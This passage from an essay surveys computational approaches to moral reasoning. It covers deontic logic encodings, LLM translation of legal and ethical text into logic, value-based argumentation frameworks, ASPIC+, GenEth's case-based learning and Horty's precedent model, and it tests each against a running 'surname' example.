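Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) uses Isabelle and conditional obligation to encode a whole ethical theory and judge actions by it. It also tests how faithful such systems are to the philosophical literature, and its own system did better on these tests than two earlier implementations of Kant's ethics. Such tests are valuable because a proof checker can't verify that a formula means what Kant meant, but they don't show whether Kant was right.

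Benzmüller and others developed the general method, LogiKEy, in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which includes the Gewirth proof as a case study. Researchers using it embed several deontic logics in higher-order logic, write an ethical theory in each, and compare what follows. Comparing logics is sensible because every deontic logic described so far has some awkward consequence. But people who can change both the logic and the premises can make almost any argument valid. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller were looking for additions that would make Gewirth's argument valid, and finding them doesn't show that his readers had already accepted them.

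### The surname argument in deontic logic

To encode the surname argument, let h mean that requests from people whose surnames begin with P count half, u that the proposer will be unhappy if those requests don't count half, e that everyone has equal standing, and m that the mime figure is correct.

| Step | Encoding | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oh | Nothing |
| 2 | None, though Nitpick could show that Oh doesn't follow from the premises so far | The demand for a reason |
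| 3 | u, and O(h/u) | That u is a reason, which could be stronger or weaker |
| 4 | e, and O(¬h/u and e) | Why e outweighs u |
| 5 | m, and O(h/m) | That this replaces a reason that failed |
| 6 | ¬m | Which of m and ¬m to give up |
| 7 | ¬O(h/m) | Why a group statistic is irrelevant to individuals |

The encoding handles step 7 fairly well. Denying O(h/m) is different from asserting O(¬h/m), so the encoding separates an undercut from a rebuttal. Step 6 is harder. Adding ¬m to premises that already contain m produces a contradiction, which a program can detect, but somebody has to decide to delete m. The same is true when a verdict contradicts a principle (feature 5). A programmer can add the requirement to treat like cases alike (feature 3) as a premise. People can dispute the standards of argument (feature 7) only from outside the logic, by choosing another one.

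The encoding loses the most at step 4. The respondent said that the proposer's unhappiness did not outweigh equal standing, which allows that it had some weight. The encoding represents only what ought to happen when both are present. Even this works only if equal standing holds in some worlds and fails in others. If equal standing is a basic moral truth, it holds in all worlds, and O(h/u) contradicts O(¬h/u and e). The respondent would then have to say that the proposer's unhappiness was no reason at all.

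Supporters of defeasible deontic logics reply that these losses come from the choice of logic. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, describe a system with rules that hold by default and a list of which rules beat which. To prove a conclusion, the program needs a rule that supports it and applies to the facts. It must then deal with every rule for the opposite conclusion, by showing either that the rule doesn't apply or that a stronger applicable rule beats it. The surname argument needs three rules:

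- *Unhappy*: u ⇒ Oh
- *Equal*: e ⇒ O¬h
- *Mime*: m ⇒ Oh

Suppose a programmer specifies that *Equal* beats *Unhappy*. After step 4 the program can prove O¬h, although *Unhappy* still applies. At step 5 *Mime* applies too, and nothing beats it, so the program can prove neither Oh nor O¬h. At step 6 *Mime* stops applying, because its premise is false, and the program can prove O¬h again. This passes the test of deleting step 6, and the conflict never makes everything obligatory. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) also allows new information to overturn earlier conclusions.

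These logics therefore recover defeasibility and, with it, much of the effect of factual correction. They don't recover weighing, because the programmer has to write down whether *Equal* beats *Unhappy*, which is what the proposer and the respondent are arguing about.

### Translating text into logic

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller wrote their formulas by hand, which is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can encode perhaps four or five pages of law a day. Several groups have therefore tried using language models instead.

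Recognising the type of a rule is fairly easy. In *PolicyKG* (2026), a small language model labelled 443 policy rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions and was right 86.9% of the time, though a simple statistical classifier reached 90.3%. Translating whole rules is harder. Horner's team tested several models on part of an Australian code for telephone companies. The models never got an obligation, permission or prohibition wrong. But in the most precise set-up, only 81% of their rules fully matched a rule written by experts, and no set-up recovered more than 69% of the experts' rules.

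Errors add up when a program has to apply many rules to a case. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) had models translate statutes and case facts into Prolog, an ordinary logic programming language. The best result on a set of difficult tax cases was 44.4%, and many of the programs ran without errors but gave wrong answers. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models look up statutes as they needed them, which raised the best scores, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks. The models in *DeonticBench* date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

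Moral text has received less attention. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, collected 103 short arguments, 47 of them about medical ethics. Each had premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. A language model translated these into a given logic, and Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model saw where it had failed and could revise the explanation, up to three times. The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were:

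| Logic | Proofs found (of 103) | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with no built-in "ought" | 41 | 2.9% |
| Standard deontic logic | 80 | 1.9% |
| Ranked worlds | 53 | 12.6% |
| Carmo and Jones | 77 | 5.8% |

None of these logics has an operator for "is a reason for". In one case, a feverish and confused patient refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. According to the explanation, his refusal would normally be a reason against treating him, but his confusion undercuts that reason. Only the Carmo and Jones version produced a proof. It did so by replacing the undercut with a preference that gives the duty to treat precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

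The success rates also overstate the quality of the translations. Since the model is given the conclusion, it can add whatever premise makes the proof work. For the confused patient, the standard-logic version added the premise that you ought to treat when the benefit is the primary consideration and the reason against treatment is undercut. This premise nearly states the conclusion. Farjami and colleagues note that they study only what explains the verdicts and make no claim about which are right. With suitable premises, the same procedure could produce a valid proof of the opposite verdict.

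There may be no correct translation. Horner's team cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded the same parts of Australian copyright law. Only about 3% of their rules agreed in meaning, and agreement rose to between 26% and 53% after they settled on a shared vocabulary. A court can eventually decide what a statute means, but no one has the authority to decide what the respondent meant by "outweigh".

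## Argumentation frameworks: moral argument as a graph of attacks

Computational argumentation starts from a dispute, whereas deontic logic starts from sentences and works out what follows from them. Researchers record which arguments people have given and which of them conflict, then calculate which ones a reasonable person could accept together. Dung wanted to make precise the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best," and his 1995 paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave this approach its standard form.

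In Dung's example, two people from countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for not recognising his own. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. Neither has won yet, because both arguments rest on the same reasoning. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist one, which would justify refusing to recognise it. He wins if nobody answers this.

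Dung represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Drawn as a graph, the arguments are nodes and the attacks are arrows. The nodes have no content, so only their arrows matter. He then defines several kinds of set:

- A set is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks any argument in it.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
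- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred* set is an admissible set that would stop being admissible if it grew any larger.
- The *grounded* set, for a finite graph, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks. We then add every argument that the set defends, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

Nothing attacks the remark about terrorism, so it enters the grounded set first. It attacks the reply about mutual recognition and so defends the first speaker's opening argument, which enters next. The grounded set can also be empty. In a well-known example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, and so presumably a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so presumably not a pacifist. These two arguments attack each other, so the grounded set is empty and a cautious reasoner accepts neither. There are two preferred sets, each containing one of the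 arguments, so a bolder reasoner may accept either.

### The surname argument as a graph

Step 1 of the surname argument is a claim without a reason and step 2 is a request for one, so only steps 3 to 7 become nodes. Steps 3 and 5 are arguments for the proposal and step 4 is an argument against it, so step 4 and each of the other two attack each other. Steps 6 and 7 attack step 5, and nothing attacks steps 6 or 7.

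| After step | Grounded set | Preferred sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | {3} | {3} |
| 4 | empty | {3} and {4} |
| 5 | empty | {3, 5} and {4} |
| 6 | {6} | {3, 6} and {4, 6} |
| 7 | {6, 7} | {3, 6, 7} and {4, 6, 7} |

To calculate the last grounded set, we begin with steps 6 and 7, which have no attackers. They rule out step 5. Step 4 can't enter because step 3 attacks it and nothing in the set attacks step 3. Step 3 can't enter for the same reason, so the calculation stops. A cautious reasoner now knows that the argument from mime has failed, but has no verdict on the proposal.

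This handles defeasibility (feature 2) well, since a new node can remove a previously acceptable argument. It also passes the test for factual correction. If we delete step 6 from the first six steps, step 5 returns to one of the preferred sets. If we delete it from all seven, step 5's status doesn't change, which is also correct because step 7 alone defeats the argument from mime.

The outcome depends on how we read step 4. In the graph, it is an argument for the opposite conclusion, so steps 3 and 4 attack each other. But the respondent might have meant only that the proposer's reason is too weak. In that case, step 4 attacks step 3 and nothing attacks step 4, so the grounded set is {4, 6, 7} and the proposal has no surviving support. Whoever draws the arrows therefore has to decide the point in dispute, which is whether unhappiness can answer equal standing.

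Jeromela's bachelor's thesis, *Semi-Abstract Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (2019), gives another moral dispute in which having the last word isn't enough to win. Two friends disagree about whether to give a beggar money or food. The one who favours food speaks last and defeats an objection, but the main arguments for money and for food still attack each other. Jeromela suggests that the friends are stuck because their arguments rest on different values.

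### Values and audiences

Trevor Bench-Capon added values to Dung's graphs to represent disagreements about how to rank values. *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* gives the example of a debate about taxes. One side wants to raise them to promote equality, and the other wants to lower them to promote enterprise. Each side accepts that the other's policy would have its intended effect, and both think equality and enterprise are good, but they disagree about which matters more.

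In his version, each argument has a label for the value it promotes, and an *audience* is a ranking of values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. We delete the failed attacks and calculate the accepted sets as before. If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred set, which is also its grounded set. "Fact" counts as a value that every audience must rank highest, because ranking anything above it would be wishful thinking.

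In the surname argument, step 3 promotes the proposer's satisfaction, step 4 promotes equality and step 6 states a fact. Step 5 appeals to desert. So does step 7, on the reading that people deserve penalties only for what they themselves have done. Two audiences then get different results:

| Ranking | Attacks that fail | Accepted arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Fact, equality, desert, satisfaction | 3 on 4, and 5 on 4 | 4, 6, 7 |
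| Fact, satisfaction, desert, equality | 4 on 3, and 4 on 5 | 3, 6, 7 |

The first audience rejects the proposal and the second accepts it, although they agree about the facts, the arguments and the attacks, and both have followed the procedure correctly. Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every audience accepts it, *subjectively acceptable* if only some do, and *indefensible* if none does. Steps 6 and 7 are objectively acceptable, and steps 3 and 4 are subjectively acceptable. Step 5, the argument about mime, is indefensible, so people who disagree about the proposal should still agree to drop that argument.

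With fact at the top, there are six ways to rank the other three values. The proposal is accepted under four of these rankings after step 5, but under only three after step 6. The result changes for the audience that ranks desert first, then equality, then satisfaction. That audience thought that mime justified the penalty, and changes its mind when it learns that the figure is false. The correction doesn't change the verdict under the other five rankings, because those verdicts already rested on other grounds. This fits feature 4, which requires that a fact change a moral conclusion only for someone whose reasons depend on it.

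Bench-Capon's main example shows how complicated this can become. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic who is out, and uses some of hers. The debate begins with three arguments:

- A: Hal may use someone else's property to save his life (life).
- B: It is wrong to infringe property rights (property). This attacks A.
- C: If Hal compensates Carla, he has not infringed her rights (property). This attacks B.

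Every audience accepts A and C, so Hal may take the insulin but must pay for it. A legal theorist then adds D, which says that nobody should die because they are poor, so Hal could take the insulin even if he couldn't pay, and payment can't be a condition. D promotes the value of life and attacks C. Audiences that rank life first no longer insist on payment, but those that rank property first still do. Both still accept A. Without values, D would defeat C, B would then defeat A, and Hal could not take the insulin.

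Suppose someone now attacks A by objecting, on the value of life, that Hal endangered Carla's life. A defender can answer that proper compensation removes the danger, but this answer relies on C. An audience that ranks life first has already rejected C, so it must reject A too. Oddly, only an audience that ranks property above life can still accept that Hal was allowed to save his own life. If Carla in fact had plenty of insulin, the objection fails and every audience accepts A again.

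Ranking whole values is crude. For an audience that puts life above property, no argument from property can defeat an argument from life, even if the risk to life is tiny and the loss of property is enormous. Ranking also doesn't help when both arguments promote the same value, as when a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people. This dilemma doesn't seem to come from a mistake, although Bench-Capon regards a cycle of attacks within one value as a sign of faulty reasoning, except where the facts are uncertain.

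The framework allows people to acknowledge a reason without acting on it. An audience that ranks life first accepts both that Hal was justified and that infringing Carla's property was wrong, even though one argument attacks the other. Bench-Capon still calls this set of arguments conflict-free because the attack fails. Modgil and Prakken (2018) argue for a revised definition of conflict-free sets in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*.

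Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, think it is useful to keep the losing argument. In their example, a government considers speed cameras, which would save lives but intrude on privacy. If it ranks life above privacy, the privacy argument fails to stop the cameras, but nothing has defeated it. They call such an argument ineffective. If the government could afford to teach motorists to drive better instead, and this also saved lives, Atkinson and Bench-Capon would choose teaching, because nobody would then have to override the concern about privacy. The deontic encoding of step 4 lost the weight that an overridden argument still has.

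### Building the arguments from rules

Dung's nodes have no internal structure, so the graph doesn't show whether an attack hits a premise, a conclusion or the step between them. ASPIC+ supplies that structure by building arguments out of premises and rules. Modgil and Prakken, in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, trace the framework back to the philosopher John Pollock's work. An encoder can enter premises as axioms or as ordinary premises, and only the latter can be attacked. Rules can be defeasible or strict, and strict rules guarantee their conclusions.

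Step 5 might consist of one ordinary premise and two defeasible rules:

- *m*: People whose surnames begin with P give 90% of mime performances.
- *r₁*: If *m*, they deserve less.
- *r₂*: If they deserve less, their requests should count half.

Step 6 undermines *m*, step 4 rebuts the conclusion and step 7 undercuts *r₁*. Each defeasible rule has a name, so an argument can undercut a rule by concluding that the named rule does not apply. The program works out these attacks from the premises and rules, so nobody has to draw the arrows by hand. Since undercuts don't depend on strength, no ranking of values can protect step 5 from step 7. In Bench-Capon's graph, labelling step 7 "equality" would have let an audience that ranked desert higher ignore it.

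Rules can also represent some revision of principles (feature 5). Suppose the rule for equal standing gives weight to the proposer's wish to see others demoted. An encoder can add an exception that undercuts the rule for such wishes, but a person has to notice the problem and write the exception. The formalism also allows a rule that penalises people with a particular surname, since that rule is as well formed as any other, so feature 3 depends on who writes the rules.

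Douglas Walton's *argument schemes* help with the choice of rules. A scheme is a common pattern of reasoning with a list of critical questions for challenging it. In one scheme, a person ought to perform an action because it would be enough to achieve their goal. The critical questions are whether there are other ways to achieve the goal, whether the action is possible, whether the person has other goals, and whether the action has other consequences. Atkinson and Bench-Capon thought this gave no basis for choosing between alternatives, so they added values. In their version, we should perform an action in the present circumstances to bring about new ones, which would achieve a goal and promote a value. They list seventeen critical questions for it.

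Step 3 fits this pattern. The action is to count certain requests half, the goal is a society where these people are not equal citizens, and the value is the proposer's satisfaction. One critical question is whether the action has a side effect that damages some other value, which step 4 answers. Another is whether the same value could be promoted in a different way. Nobody in the dialogue raises this, but the proposer might be just as happy if she got over her dislike. A third is whether the value is legitimate, which is the disagreement between the utilitarian and the follower of Scanlon about what counts as a reason (feature 7). The scheme helps a machine raise that question but not answer it.

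Atkinson and Bench-Capon also describe a program called PARMENIDES, which presents a government policy in this form and asks members of the public which parts they reject. A count of votes for and against would not show whether someone who opposes the policy doubts that it will work or dislikes its aims.

### The contractualist framework

In August 2026, Marcos-Vidal and colleagues used ASPIC+ to work out whether an action is justifiable to each person it affects. They call the method a hypothetical negotiation, because the program constructs the reasons that each person could give. A reason links a proposition, a value and a person. For each combination, the person has a weight for how strongly the proposition bears on the value, and a minimum weight for the reason to be worth raising. The program discards reasons that fall below this minimum. The filter comes from *Value-Based Reasoning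 in ASPIC+*, by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek.

Their example concerns a household machine that knows someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. It is talking to another person in the house, perhaps the smoker's partner, and must decide whether to reveal this. The limit is 2 for everyone, and these are the weights:

| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason falls below the limit and drops out. The program then applies four rules:

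1. Someone who owns information and isn't the one receiving it has a privacy concern.
2. If they have a privacy concern and regard the information as sensitive, the machine should not disclose it.
3. If the owner has consented, rule 2 does not apply.
4. If disclosure would serve the receiver's autonomy, the machine should disclose.

The smoker owns the information and hasn't consented, so rules 1 and 2 produce an argument against disclosure with a weight of 3. Rule 4 produces an argument for disclosure, based on the partner's autonomy, with a weight of 2. The smoker's autonomy reason also passed the filter, but rule 4 doesn't apply to it because the smoker isn't receiving the information. The two arguments rebut each other, and the machine keeps the secret because the argument against disclosure has more weight. If the smoker had consented, rule 3 would undercut the privacy argument and the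 machine would tell the partner.

Only the strongest single reasons matter, as Scanlon's theory requires, so ten housemates with autonomy reasons of weight 2 would not outweigh the smoker's reason of weight 3. Wallner and colleagues had instead given each person a separate graph and accepted only the arguments that survived in all of them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues found this too cautious. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint, the pedestrian and the car's owner might have no accepted argument in common, and the method would give the car no verdict.

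Putting everyone's reasons in one graph avoids that deadlock, but it requires assuming that one person's 3 is stronger than another's 2. Suppose the proposer gives her wellbeing a weight of 3, and Parker gives his equal standing a weight of 2. If rules connect both reasons to the proposal, the program approves it, and would still approve it if a thousand more people shared Parker's reason. Scanlon's ban on idiosyncratic reasons would probably exclude the proposer's reason, and the framework is meant to enforce that ban by expressing every reason in terms of a general value. But "this damages my wellbeing" is a general description that also fits an idiosyncratic aversion. To exclude her reason, a designer would have to write the rules so that no chain of them leads from it to a conclusion.

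Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge several limits. People could exaggerate their weights in order to win. The link between the strength of an argument and what someone could reasonably reject is still informal. The program gives a single verdict with no exchange of replies, and it judges one action at a time, although the moral significance of a choice often depends on earlier ones. It can't find a relevant value that is missing from its list. Reasoning in ASPIC+ can require a lot of computation, and they have not analysed how much their version needs. They illustrate the framework with this one household example and report no trials with a working machine.

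### Who fills in the graph

All these methods need someone to supply the arguments and either the attacks or the rules that generate them. Bench-Capon assumes that the people in a dispute already agree on the arguments and attacks. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that system designers would usually assign the weights, or the machine would infer them from context.

A program might instead extract the arguments from what people say or write, a task called *argument mining*. In *Argumentation Schemes & Their Application in Argument Mining*, Walton proposed using schemes to identify arguments in ordinary text. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli's work, in the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues, is a step towards this. She studies ethical debates from Kialo, a website where users post claims for and against a thesis. To classify an argument, she answers a series of questions about it, such as whether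 it relies on somebody's opinion and whether it recommends an action because of its results.

Her abortion example starts from the claim that legal access improves women's health and safety, which she classifies as an argument from positive consequences. One critical question for that scheme is whether there are also bad consequences. The claim that abortion harms women answers that question, so it counts as an attack. The scheme therefore helps to identify attacks in the graph as well as arguments. But there are many competing lists of schemes, and Walton's alone has 60, so she first had to combine two lists into a classification that suits ethical debate.

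Her paper describes this preparation but gives no accuracy figures for a program. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest that a language model could generate the arguments needed for a particular case, but they haven't tested this. The nearest evidence is from law, where the models Horner's team tested missed many of the experts' rules. Moral disputes are probably harder, because speakers leave more unsaid and there is often no expert version to compare with. Small errors can also have large effects. In the surname argument, the respondent doesn't win on the cautious reading, but does if the arrow from step 3 to step 4 is left out.

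### Acceptable to whom?

Even with a perfect graph, these methods show only which arguments are acceptable given the attacks and rankings. That looks like a serious weakness if we want a machine to reach good values. An audience can rank the proposer's satisfaction above equality and accept her proposal, and the methods cannot detect the error.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend this relativity with an idea from the philosopher John Searle. Our beliefs have to fit the one world that exists, so factual disputes have right answers. When we decide what to do, we try to make the world fit our desires, and perfectly rational people with full information may still want different futures. A framework should therefore show that they agree about mime and disagree only about how to rank satisfaction and equality, without declaring either of them mistaken.

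That is useful, and most arguments would go better if the people in them knew this much. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon's examples of what people may rationally want include a preference for vanilla over chocolate ice cream, while the respondent thinks the proposer has ranked the values wrongly, not that she is expressing a taste. People give reasons for such rankings, and the basic framework can't represent those reasons because it takes the ranking as an input. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do describe dialogues in which one person tries to change another's ranking before returning to the original argument.

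The record isn't fully impartial either. Bench-Capon assumes that everyone accepts the values in the graph as worth promoting. Whoever adds "the proposer's satisfaction" as a label has already decided that unhappiness at other people's equality matters, and only how it ranks against other values remains open.

A machine that has to act also needs a way to choose when audiences disagree. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe an early model of court cases about hunted animals in which the plaintiff bore the burden of proof and won only if his claim was in every preferred set. In *Pierson v. Post* (1805), Post was chasing a fox when Pierson killed it and carried it off. One argument was that pursuit alone didn't make the fox Post's, which kept the law clear. The opposing argument was that a reasonable prospect of catching it was enough, which encouraged a useful activity. The two attacked each other,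 so the burden of proof favoured Pierson, who did win in court.

The same rule defeats the proposal in the surname argument, because the preferred set {4, 6, 7} doesn't support it. But this works only because the proposer is asking for a change. In a country that already gave these people's requests half weight, the respondent would have the burden of proof, and the penalty would stay.

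## GenEth and the logic of precedent: learning principles from decided cases

Deontic logic and argumentation frameworks both need someone to say in advance which reason takes priority when two conflict. A court or a hospital ethics committee usually decides one case at a time, and a ranking of reasons emerges from its decisions. A machine could also start from verdicts on particular cases and work out a principle that fits them.

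The philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson came to this idea after trying a simpler one. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program Jeremy, which adds up pleasure as the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham proposed. It scores each person's pleasure from −2 to 2 and multiplies the score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on how likely the pleasure is. Suppose that counting Parker's requests half would very likely make him very unhappy (−1.6) and very likely make three people who share the proposer's tastes somewhat happy (0.8 each). The total is 0.8, so Jeremy ranks halving his requests above an alternative that scores zero.

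Anderson and colleagues rejected utilitarianism because it can permit violations of individual rights. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed several duties, each of which holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross offered only intuition for telling which duty is stronger. They designed their next program, MedEthEx, to learn this from cases.

### Whether to accept a refusal

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient rejects a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's life and respecting autonomy. An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from 2 to −2.

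In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores 2 for harm, 2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while accepting scores −2, −2 and 2. The ethicist's verdict is to accept. Subtracting the rejected action's scores from the preferred action's gives −4, −4 and 3. The program learned from four such cases:

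| Refusal | Verdict | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Medicine for the symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because the patient has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

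Reversing the signs in each row gives an example of the wrong choice. The program then uses *inductive logic programming*, which searches for a logical rule that is true of all the right choices and none of the wrong ones. The rule it found prefers an action to its alternative if the differences meet at least one of these conditions:

- autonomy is at least 3;
- harm is at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
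- harm is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- benefit is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

Under this rule, the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or cost the patient a large improvement in quality of life. The scales allow 18 cases of this dilemma, and the rule determines what to do in each. The worker should accept the refusal in the nine cases where the patient is fully autonomous and in two of the other nine.

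A weighted sum of the duties could not have produced these verdicts. Call the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy *a*, *b* and *c*. Case 3 requires 2*a* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*c*, so *a* + *b* must be greater than *c*. But case 1 requires 4*a* + 4*b* to be less than 3*c*, so *a* + *b* must be less than three quarters of *c*. No positive weights satisfy both. In these verdicts, no amount of harm or benefit to the patient can outweigh full autonomy.

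Part of the rule goes beyond the four verdicts. The third condition implies that slight harm is enough to justify trying again, but every training case with harm also had some loss of benefit. A rule that required both would fit the four cases equally well. The program selects conditions that restrict as few duties as possible, so it chose the simpler one. Anderson and colleagues count its answers in the other fourteen cases as correct, and say that the rule supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. That may be right, but the four verdicts alone don't establish it.

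Much of the moral judgement also happens before the program runs. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is free from outside pressure and from internal constraints such as irrational fears. If someone scoring case 1 decided that the patient's religious belief came from such a fear, the autonomy score for accepting would fall from 2 to 1, and under the third condition the health worker should then try again. The scorer therefore has to judge whether a religious conviction can be an irrational fear, which is a harder question than any left to the program.

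### From one dilemma to many

Anderson and Anderson's *GenEth* (2014) extended the method to any dilemma with two options. GenEth has no built-in list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names the features that matter and gives a verdict. The program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. It starts with a principle so general that it covers both right and wrong choices, then raises the minimum scores until the principle covers no wrong ones. If this also excludes a right choice, the program adds an alternative condition that covers it.

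One GenEth example is a car that can take control from its driver. Suppose the ethicist enters two drivers who are speeding equally, and says that the car should take over from the first but not the second. GenEth reports a contradiction, because two cases with the same features can't have different verdicts. The ethicist might then add that the second driver is taking someone to hospital, which makes preventing harm a new feature. This turns universalizability (feature 3) into a working procedure, in which the ethicist has to identify a difference between two cases whenever their verdicts differ.

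However, the procedure accepts any difference between cases. An ethicist who wanted Parker's requests to count half and Barker's to count in full would get the same report of a contradiction. The ethicist could then resolve it by adding the feature "surname begins with P".

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists. The questions covered driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medicine, and the refusal of treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her, the figure is 95 out of 112, or 85%. There was no question on which a majority disagreed with the program. The refusal of treatment drew the most disagreement.

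About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Agreement on those cases mainly shows that other ethicists share the verdicts GenEth was given. It is weaker evidence that the learned principles work on new cases.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to any reliance on intuitions because intuitions conflict. They instead derive principles from formal conditions that an agent's reasons must meet to be coherent. Anderson and Anderson accept that ethicists sometimes disagree, and think machines shouldn't make decisions where they do. That limit is sensible for a medical adviser, but it leaves GenEth with no decided cases to learn from when a utilitarian and a follower of Scanlon disagree about what counts as a reason.

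### How a decision ranks reasons

GenEth does not use the ethicist's reasons for a verdict. In common-law countries, where law develops through decided cases, judges usually state their reasons, and those reasons affect how later judges may rule. The philosopher John Horty has given a formal account of how this works, most fully in his book on the common law (Horty 2025).

He describes a case by its *factors*, each of which favours one side. A decision consists of the factors present, the outcome and the reason for it, which is one or more of the factors on the winning side. The decision ranks that reason, and any stronger reason that adds factors on the same side, above the losing factors in the case, together or separately. A later decision is allowed if the rankings stay consistent, meaning that no two reasons each rank above the other.

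Suppose a committee decides whether requests count in full or half, and the surname argument comes before it as Parker's case.

In *Parker*, a committee must decide whether to count Parker's request in full or by half. He is an equal citizen, which favours counting it in full. The proposer will be unhappy if the committee does so, which favours counting it by half. The committee counts it in full because he is an equal citizen, and this decision ranks equal standing above the proposer's unhappiness.

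Quinn is also an equal citizen but has sent in the same request twice, so the committee counts each copy as half a request. Its decision ranks duplication above equal standing. This is consistent with Parker's case, where there was no duplicate.

*Price* is an equal citizen who sent her request twice, and the proposer will be unhappy if it counts in full. But Price owned up before the count. The committee could consider these decisions:

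| Decision and reason | What it would rank higher | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Half, because the proposer is unhappy | Unhappiness above equal standing | No, because of Parker |
| Half, because of the duplicate | Duplication above equal standing and honesty together | Yes |
| Full, because Price is an equal citizen | Equal standing above duplication | No, because of Quinn |
| Full, because she is an equal citizen and was honest | Equal standing and honesty together above duplication and unhappiness together | Yes |

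Precedent therefore allows either outcome but rules out some reasons for it. Horty's earlier paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* proves that this account is equivalent to the more familiar view that judges follow earlier rules but may narrow them, provided the narrowed rule still gives the same result in the earlier cases. A judge could narrow the rule from Parker's case, "equal citizens' requests count in full", by adding "unless they send them twice".

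In the defeasible deontic logic that Horner and colleagues describe, a programmer had to specify whether *Equal* outranks *Unhappy*. Here the ranking comes from Parker's case, though somebody still has to decide that case. The order in which the committee decides cases also matters, because its decision in Price's case will limit how it can decide similar ones. A second committee could start from the same two precedents, decide Price's case differently and end up with a different ranking, without either committee making a logical mistake.

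The proposer can also avoid being bound by Parker's case. At step 5 she offers a new factor, the mime statistic, and no earlier decision ranks it against equal standing. The committee may rely on it, because precedent only rules out reasons that have already lost. Horty's account handles step 6 well, since a false statistic isn't a factor in the case. But it doesn't settle step 7, where the respondent denies that a fact about a group can favour penalising one of its members, because it takes as given the list of factors and which side each one favours.

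### Building up norms for a machine

Canavotto (2023), in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, presented a method she developed with Horty for giving machines norms through precedents. One possible application is a robot childminder. Suppose one parent lets a child leave her vegetables because she is ill, and on another day the other parent makes her eat them although a friend is waiting outside. The robot stores both decisions with their reasons and keeps its own choices consistent with them. Neither parent has to foresee every situation or write a general rule, and the robot's ranking of reasons gradually combines both parents' views.

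Parents also contradict each other, and then the basic account fails, because no new decision can make an inconsistent ranking consistent. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* studies a more general version, suggested by Horty, that works even when past decisions conflict. One way to do this is to forbid only new conflicts. The robot could then keep making decisions despite an old disagreement about bedtime, though this wouldn't settle which parent was right.

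Other researchers are combining precedent with language processing. WWTF, a research fund in Vienna, describes the AXAIS project, in which Horty works with the logician Ciabattoni and the AI researcher Mateis, one of Horner's co-authors. They aim to translate large bodies of rules, such as traffic codes, into a form that machines can use, and to derive complex norms from simple decisions. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) argue that people interpret general rules differently and that such rules miss details of the situation. They use past decisions to align human and AI judgements. Feng, Chen and colleagues, in *Case Repositories*, likewise propose using collections of cases to align AI.

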